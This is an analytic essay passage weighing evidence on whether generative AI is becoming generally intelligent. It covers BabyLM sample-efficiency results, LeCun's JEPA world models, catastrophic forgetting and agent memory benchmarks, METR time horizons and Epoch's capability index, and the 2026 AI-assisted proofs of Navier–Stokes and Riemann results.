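The child and the model learn different things from these words, though. A five-year-old can't draft a contract or write software, and much of a model's training text goes towards such skills. A fairer comparison tests how well a model learns one skill from as many words as a child gets. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words.

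The usual test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues reviewed the leading entries from the first three contests. The best was GPT-BERT, from 2024, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. A GPT-2 model, whose design is closer to that of commercial systems, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

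The gap on common grammar is fairly small, and ten times as much text closed only part of it. The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. GPT-2 scored 65% on a set of these after training on 10 million words. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

To turn "the boy who is hungry is crying" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Most questions a child hears come from simpler sentences with only one "is", so "move the first one" fits them just as well. The wrong rule in Marcus's copying experiment also fitted its training data. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children choose the right rule because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove his argument.

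A network without such constraints has more rules to eliminate. Training also adjusts the weights only slightly for each example, so a rare construction has little effect unless it is repeated many times. BabyLM entrants partly get around this by repeating the data. Since the third contest, a model may be trained on its text up to ten times, so one with 100 million words may process a billion in all. This gives the models an advantage over children, who hear each sentence once, though Bazin and colleagues note that the organisers once defended repetition by saying that people can return to their memories.

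The comparison is less generous to the models in other ways. The entries are small, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose strongly with the computing power that entrants used, even though the amount of text was fixed. Children also hear speech from people who point at things and react to what the child says. Bazin and colleagues found that replacing encyclopaedia text with transcripts of talk with children made no consistent difference to the models. They take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, but it might also mean that the transcripts leave out whatever makes such talk useful to a child.

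A developer who already has trillions of words of training text may not care that a child needs far fewer. A model trained on that text can often learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, and one way of applying Chollet's measure counts the earlier training as built-in knowledge. The inefficiency matters most where training data is scarce, as with the missing psychotherapy recordings, or where a skill changes faster than people write about it.

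### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, however, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that a child receives roughly as much visual information in the first four years of life as there is in all public text on the internet. He put that text at about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

If a child is awake for eleven hours a day, four years contain about 58 million waking seconds. LeCun's figure therefore implies that the eyes deliver

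10¹⁴ bytes / 58,000,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 million bytes per second.

At about six bytes per word, 10¹⁴ bytes of text is some 17 trillion words, or more than 300,000 times what a five-year-old has heard. The child therefore looks extremely efficient if one counts only words, but not at all efficient if one also counts visual input.

LeCun concludes that no system can reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. But his calculation also weakens the argument from sample efficiency, because if children need as much data as language models do, critics can't also say that children learn from very little.

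However, raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 100 million bytes and learns almost nothing from them, while a short warning about a hot stove may be worth remembering for life. Chollet's formula would count only the relevant information, which nobody knows how to extract from either total. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be essential to general intelligence, though these children still learn a great deal from touch, sound and movement.

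Adding images has not yet made language learning more efficient either. In the 2024 BabyLM challenge, no entry in the track for models that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' own models. LeCun would probably blame the way those models process images, which he wants to replace.

### Why new training erases old skills

A company could, in principle, keep adjusting its model's weights as people use the model. But the same weights serve many tasks, and training on new data measures only the error on that data, so the model can get worse at tasks it had already learned. Researchers now call this problem catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of learning on the job, traces its discovery to 1989.

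Two weights are enough to show it. Suppose a network has weights w₁ and w₂, and its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The network has learned an old task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2, with both weights at 1. In a new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training on the new task can change only w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on the new data alone could not move w₂ to −1.

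Researchers have several remedies. In replay, they mix old examples with the new ones, which here would lead training to the weights 3 and −1. They can instead penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but this would stop w₁ somewhere between 1 and 3 and leave both answers partly wrong. They can also freeze the old weights and add a small set of new ones for each task, though the system then needs a way to select the right set.

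Large models can still lose old skills when they are trained on new ones. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a model to copy worked solutions in mathematics made it much worse at following instructions, but reinforcement learning on the same problems did not. The amount of forgetting therefore depends heavily on the training method. Developers who release a new model every few months can avoid much of the problem by training on old and new material together, but the model then learns on the company's schedule rather than from each mistake as it happens.

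### Notes in place of new weights

Most agents instead keep their weights fixed and store what they learn elsewhere. *Continual Learning Exam* describes both approaches with one formula,

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where θ stands for the weights, s for stored material such as notes, e for the latest experience and U for the procedure that updates them. When the weights are frozen, θ never changes, and all learning has to go into s.

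An agent can learn after training by keeping the whole record of its work in the prompt, which preserves every detail until the prompt is full. It can also write notes or reusable programs to files and look them up later, or summarise the record (compaction), which saves space but loses some detail. None of these methods overwrites an old skill in the weights, and a person can read the notes and delete a bad one. *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, in The News International, reports LeCun's complaint that language models have no long-term memory and don't learn from new experience. This is true of a model on its own, but only partly true of an agent that can save and reread files.

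Stored notes do not always help. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a test in which leaving recent history in the prompt worked better than several purpose-built memory systems. In another study, a language model repeatedly condensed its stored notes. The notes improved its performance for a while, but with further rewriting they became worse than having no notes at all. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) warns that letting stored memories grow without limit harms agents, because errors spread from old entries to new work.

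*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is the most realistic test of this kind so far. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer's team uses an outdated processor design. The agent must work out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, investigate a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, check the security of the result and write a notice for customers. Later assignments build on earlier findings. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it doesn't reach count as failures.

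The researchers tested eleven models in four harnesses, with frozen weights and with notes that carried over from one task to the next. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each and 47.7% when it could correct its work once after feedback.

| Assignment | Tasks in which the agent reached it | Tasks in which it passed | Pass rate among those reached |
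|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

Opus 5 completed only 28 of the 120 tasks, but the last column shows no steady decline, so the low total does not by itself show a failure to build on experience. Most of the drop from 103 to 28 comes from having to pass five hard assignments in a row. To pass each assignment, the agent must meet every requirement, and there are 27 on average. An agent that met each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 58% of assignments.

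The last column doesn't prove that the agent learned, either. The tasks in which it got furthest were probably easier, and there was no matching group of agents without notes. The researchers say that resetting an agent's memory before each task would show how much the notes from earlier tasks contribute. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a July study of agents with frozen weights, makes a similar comparison. Its control agent can already search the whole collection of tasks, which isolates the effect of stored experience. The study also points out that earlier work reported success on single trials without checking whether the improvement was reliable.

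Scores in the October exam depended heavily on the harness, the software surrounding the model. When they could use feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra was not tested, so the exam doesn't show how the strongest system of September 2026 would do.

Even the slowest run took only about 102 hours of working time, so the exam can't show whether an agent would keep improving over months. A new employee is still settling in after that long. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), also from October, argues that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments. It adds that many tests check only whether an agent remembers something, when they should check whether it acts better as a result.

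Stored notes are probably enough for much office work, where the things to learn are a client's preferences, the location of a file or the cause of last week's error. They are less promising for skills that are hard to put into words. A person can read an excellent book about playing the violin and still not be able to play it. Similarly, written advice hardly helped the weaker agents in the experiments with obscure programming languages.

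### Predicting what matters and ignoring the rest

LeCun thinks language models also lack the ability to predict what their actions will do, which he considers more basic than memory and necessary for an agent. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action". He left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action.

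"Cannot" is too strong, since Astra predicted the effects of its actions in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games had exact rules and clean pictures. LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, where much of what happens is impossible to predict in detail.

His example, from a BBC interview reported in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”, așa că ce urmează*, is a pen standing on its tip. Even a small child knows that it will fall when someone lets go, but nobody can say in which direction. If a model has to predict the next picture pixel by pixel, the prediction that minimises its average error is a blur of pens lying in every direction, which matches no real outcome.

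LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), avoids drawing the picture. An encoder, E, turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it, called a representation. A predictor, P, then sees the representation of one part of the video, x, and tries to predict that of a hidden part, y. Training reduces the distance

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖.

If the direction of the fall is unpredictable, the encoder can leave it out and still record that the pen is now lying down. But if the encoder gave the same numbers for every video, the distance would be zero even though the system had learned nothing, so designers need to add a safeguard.

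The example is a good argument against predicting one average picture but a weaker one against generative models in general. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can represent several outcomes at once, and many video generators produce one sharp possibility at a time instead of an average. JEPA's remaining advantage is that it uses less computing power, because it doesn't predict the exact position of every leaf and shadow. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this approach to images needed substantially less computation than two common alternatives, one of which learns by filling in missing pixels.

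### What V-JEPA 2 can do

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the best-known test of the idea. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of unlabelled internet video. According to the survey *World Models*, it then recognised actions such as pushing or dropping an object in one collection of short clips with 77.3% accuracy. When it had to predict the next action in cooking videos, the correct one was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. The survey called these results state of the art, but the system still failed to anticipate most of the actions in the cooking videos.

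The developers then gave it fewer than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements, so that it could learn what actions do. To move an object, the system compares a camera image of the scene with a picture of the goal. It imagines the results of many possible sequences of movements and chooses the one for which

‖predicted representation − representation of the goal‖

is smallest. After each movement, it can look again and make a new plan.

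In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the system picked up objects and put them down elsewhere without being trained for those tasks. It had generalised to new places from a small amount of robot data. But *V-JEPA 2* (2025) states that the system worked towards "given subgoals", so people supplied the intermediate steps for longer tasks. Breaking a task into steps is a large part of what a household robot would have to do for itself.

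V-JEPA 2 doesn't obviously learn more like a child than a language model does, either. At an estimated eleven waking hours a day, a four-year-old has seen about 16,000 hours of the world. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as much video and learned to move objects. A child's advantage may come from choosing what to look at and touch, which internet video doesn't allow.

LeCun's advice that researchers abandon generative methods for understanding the real world is hard to accept as a general rule, given other world models such as Dreamer, a system associated with Google. Dreamer plans by predicting future events, and tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima* reports that a version of it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Dreamer makes its predictions in an abstract representation, as LeCun recommends, but it learns that representation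 partly by a generative method, reconstructing the picture on the screen.

The approaches can also work together. *V-JEPA 2* describes connecting its encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos. This fits better with the view that generative models are one component of a larger system than with LeCun's description of them as a dead end.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper in which LeCun and his co-authors repeat the objection that a language model's errors compound as its answer gets longer. A world model's errors can also compound over a long task if it uses each predicted state to predict the next. Ignoring irrelevant detail should slow this down, and checking the real scene frequently can correct the errors.

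### Cats, cars and household robots

LeCun's most persuasive evidence is what machines still can't do. Systems that pass professional exams can't clear a table in an unfamiliar house. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his remarks at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. He said there were no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves everywhere in all conditions (Level 5), and that no machine matched a ten-year-old or a house cat.

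This is good evidence that skill with text doesn't automatically bring skill with objects, but weaker evidence about the cause. A domestic robot needs affordable hands, good sensors and enough reliability to work near children, and a better method of learning supplies none of these by itself. Science Friday contrasts warehouses, where the boxes stay the same size and in the same place, with homes, where someone is always moving something in the refrigerator. Level 5 is also an all-or-nothing standard. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but they don't meet it because they run only in areas their operators have chosen.

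A cat is also an awkward benchmark, because it inherits much of its balance and hunting behaviour. LeCun can reply that it still copes with furniture its ancestors never saw. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the roboticist Hebert gave a human example of this kind of adaptation, in which someone wakes up with a sore knee and walks a little differently without thinking about it. But Hebert also thought some of the advances behind chatbots could help build a robot's brain. If he is right, work on language models has brought useful robots somewhat closer, even if no language model ever controls one alone.

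LeCun hopes to put AMI's system to use in 2027, initially in industry. Until then, his criticism of language models has much more evidence behind it than his claim that JEPA will succeed where they fail.

How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities include seeing and hearing but not handling objects, so a system that cannot handle objects could still score 100%. OpenAI's criterion of most economically valuable work may include much physical labour. LeCun rejects the term AGI because, he argues, human intelligence is specialised too. He would judge systems by how quickly they learn new tasks, which is close to Chollet's measure, although the two recommend different remedies.

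### Imitation and consequences

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, raised a related objection in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a system trained to imitate text has no goal and doesn't learn from the consequences of its actions.

This describes pretraining well. The next word in a document is the same whatever the network predicts, so the training data show what a person wrote but never what would have happened if the network had acted on its prediction. Similarly, a student who learned chess only by guessing the next move in old games might learn to play well, but would never see an opponent exploit the student's own mistakes.

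This description fits current agents less well. When developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent to repair software, the agent's weights change according to whether its repairs pass the tests. The agent has a goal in the sense that matters here, because training makes it more likely to do whatever gets the tests to pass, including things that no programmer in its training data did.

Sutton's objection still has some force, because people learn from consequences all the time, whereas an agent's weights usually change only before its release. After that, it can learn from a mistake only by writing a note or keeping the episode in its prompt. Developers also choose the tasks and rewards, so in training the agent learns only from consequences they have chosen to score. Yue and colleagues argue that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. If they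 are right, much of what these agents know still comes from imitation, although other experiments have found exceptions to their finding.

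## The evidence that generative systems are becoming more general

Defenders of generative AI think the results of 2026 show that models can do more than imitate their training data. They point to scores that rose together across very different tests, agents that finished longer tasks, and mathematical results that can't have been in any training data. If models could only imitate, they should improve mainly on tests their developers had prepared them for, and they should be little help with questions nobody had answered.

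### Gains on many tests at once

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored higher on every test of ability for which OpenAI reported both models' results. The tests ranged from research mathematics to transcribing printed string quartets.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
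| AutomationBench | professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| BrowseComp | searching the web | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| LifeSciBench | life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

OpenAI chose these tests, and the improvements were very uneven. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an outside company compiles from several tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra's improvement therefore looks large or small depending on which tests are used.

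Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks and many companies in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has a single general ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that level scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores. No model has to take every test. Epoch AI can use the scores of models that took both an old test and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one is, and so compare models that came out years apart.

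Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has about 126 points and GPT-6 Astra has 167. The best score rose by about 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by 17 in the next 13 months.

A single number can summarise many tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Statisticians call this pattern a common factor, and psychologists find one in people's test scores too. The pattern counts against the view that a language model is "just another narrow AI" like a Go program, because a Go program that gets better at Go doesn't also get better at medicine.

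But finding a common factor doesn't show what caused it. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Newer AI models have usually had more computing power, more data and more kinds of training, so their scores in different subjects would rise together even if training in one subject didn't help with the others. In Chollet's terms, the developers might have "bought" skill in many subjects at once.

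Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second pattern in the benchmark scores, which he called "Claudiness". Claude models did better at working as agents, and worse at mathematics and images, than their general level would predict. This suggests that companies' training choices affect which tasks their models do best. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and few benchmarks test whether a system can learn a job over several months.

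### Agents that finish longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

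where t is the time a person needs and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value of h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures human time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for such a task.

A 50% chance of success is not much use to an employer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 0.6, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less.

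In METR's January 2026 table, the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, too few failures remain to estimate its horizon precisely.

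This trend is a good reply to LeCun's argument about compounding errors. If an agent runs the same risk of fatal error in every minute of human-equivalent work, its horizon is inversely proportional to that risk. Going from 60 to 320 minutes would mean cutting the risk by about four-fifths in nine months, whether by making fewer mistakes or by correcting more of them. The trend is weaker evidence about unfamiliar work, because most of METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks, although they improved on those too.

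### Problems outside the training data

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI introduced this tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which it agreed not to train on. Outsiders can't check whether it kept to the agreement. But Anthropic, which isn't known to have had such access, reached 90.2% with Claude Fable 5, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Developers may still have trained their models on similar problems, as may have happened with ARC Prize's games.

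No training set can contain the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to his 1946 unit distance conjecture, which held that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane could grow only slightly faster than n. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture.

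A language model also solved an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. Physics World reports that mathematicians had always started from Erdős's own probabilistic framing, while the model took a different approach and solved the problem in less than a page. These results refute the claim in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, at least for the models of 2026.

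In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) pointed out in May that general-purpose models had produced many of these advances without special mathematical training, but that they were still mostly reusing techniques from the existing literature. Astra's work on prime numbers, which OpenAI published with the model, also improved on people's earlier results. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra helped to lower it to 186.

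Announcements of solved problems seldom include the number that models failed to solve. A run of FrontierMath Erdős counted both, and AI solved two of 68 open problems, or about 3%, within a fixed budget. Solving two is impressive because nobody had solved any of the 68 before, but the low success rate means that the famous successes are a poor guide to how a model will do on a randomly chosen unsolved problem.

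First Proof, a test using problems the models had not seen before, also suggested great but incomplete ability. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in June, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the best model solved six of the ten problems and that the systems still fell short of top mathematicians. However, that result predates Astra and the models that followed it.

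### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By November 2026, AI companies and their researchers had claimed solutions to two of them, with very different degrees of acceptance.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

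Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force on it. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. The official problem accepts an example of breakdown even if it uses a smooth outside force, though an example without one would be a stronger result.

In September 2026, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published proofs that solutions of some forced fluid equations can break down. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of Navier–Stokes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI said that an unreleased model had found the proof and that Astra had then put it into a form that a computer could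 check. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher denied.

UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reported that mathematicians are less confident in OpenAI's solution than in the later work on the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, again with help from AI. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it soon afterwards.

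The Riemann hypothesis is in a much better position. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that, apart from the easily located zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes below any given limit stays as close as possible to a well-known estimate.

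Alpöge released a proof on the same day in November, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude. By his account, he adapted the strategy of Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar but simpler statement. Stepanov's proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had supplied.

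A Lean check can guarantee that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem. In this case, people had written the statement beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis that they had added to Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this version.

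The day after the release, two organisations responsible for Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers had run several separately written checking programs, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument. A mistake is still conceivable, but all those programs would have to have missed it.

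Mathematicians therefore accept that the proof is correct, though nobody yet understands all of it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, was excited by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reported in December that Eugenia Cheng doubted it was mathematics at all, comparing it to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter and calling it mountaineering. This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on ability, since a system that finds a correct proof has solved the problem whether or not people find the proof satisfying.

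In early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

A human mathematician may also have solved the problem. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that mathematicians were still working through it. If the proof is correct, one very good mathematician was able to solve the problem without AI, but Claude's contribution would be no less new.

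### Claims that AGI is already here

In February 2026, before most of these results, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. In their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they say that people often demand too much of machines, since no human is an expert in everything or free of mistakes. They also say that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads. By that standard, they argue, expert performance across many subjects is evidence of general intelligence, and so is success in the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

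Three critics replied in *Nature*, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus set out the reply at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say Chen and colleagues confuse statistical approximation of intelligence with intelligence itself. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers can train for them. Judges have mistaken simple chatbots such as Eugene Goostman for people.

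Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new ones, but nobody infers that pigeons can reason. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models were confident.

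The news study is good evidence of a specific weakness, because overconfidence would cause different behaviour on other questions. The general argument about mechanisms is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the original standard, but that definition counts only what an agent achieves, not how. Their better objection is that benchmarks cover too little of the range of environments the definition requires. More evidence of performance in unfamiliar environments could answer that objection, but no behaviour could answer an objection based on mechanism alone.

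Some of their evidence is also old. They cite studies from 2023 to show that AI can do only a small part of most jobs, and a forecast that it would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Neither is much evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

Company leaders went further in September. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived" after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, who had suggested that people might one day date AGI's arrival to that model, added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both men's companies benefit if customers and investors believe this. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

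The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game; a coffee test associated with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people do. The society found evidence on several dimensions, such as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, but nobody had tested the model directly on others. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

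AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with everything AI had recently done. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and a version of Claude later helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It is much easier to defend the argument that generative AI as a whole is becoming more general than the argument that a particular system is generally intelligent, because the first can draw on what all these systems can do and the second only on what that one system can do.

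### How well the critics' replies hold up

Critics can accept the new proofs and still deny that they are much evidence of general intelligence, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A company can train a model on millions of problems with known answers, run it many times on an open one and use a program to discard the failures. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports estimates that companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power for such problems.

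Results from other fields give this reply some support. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, wrote with Astra. In late November the preprint was still unverified, and other physicists disputed it. The physicist Nathaniel Craig used Astra on the problem of defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid. He called the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

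Even in mathematics, a checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended claim. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the claims in ordinary language.

Still, a checker can only accept or reject an argument, not suggest one, and there are far too many possible arguments for blind trial and error to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude must have ruled out almost all of them by some better method. So the reply explains why progress came first in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the models merely retrieved what they knew. It is unclear whether the ability extends much further. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical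 problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Astra's gains over Sol don't settle this either. It improved a lot in scientific computing but only a little in medicine and the life sciences, which fits the critics' argument. But its score on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%, even though a computer can check programs easily.

People also chose the problems and, in some cases, the strategy. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a promising approach, and VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and have to interpret the results. OpenAI's Noam Brown made a similar point about his company's model, saying that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

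But a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a problem and a method can still show great intelligence in solving it. Choosing good questions is a separate and perhaps more valuable ability, but most people never have to choose a research problem, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. This reply is therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI can replace mathematicians, but a weak one to the idea that it is becoming more general. The reply may also soon stop being true. In early December, the newsletter thezvi mentioned an OpenAI paper in which AI may have built a new theory, though mathematicians disagreed about whether it should have credited earlier work.

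Uneven reliability is a common complaint, but it is the hardest of these replies to dismiss. The model that scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. A person who could do research-level mathematics would rarely be so much worse at office work. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded that model, and thezvi judged the new one more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

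The errors are also hard to spot. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helped run First Proof, said the first round had taught the team how difficult it can be to check a model's answers. He explained in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models make mistakes no human who knew the terms would make. Such mistakes weaken the case for calling any current system an AGI, but they don't show that progress has stopped. A system can become more general while remaining unreliable, and Astra's 41.4% was more than twice Sol's score.

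### What would count against the critics

Together, the replies could protect the critics from any evidence. If successes that a computer can check don't count, and nobody can be sure of the rest, no result will ever be enough. Critics can avoid this by naming a test in advance.

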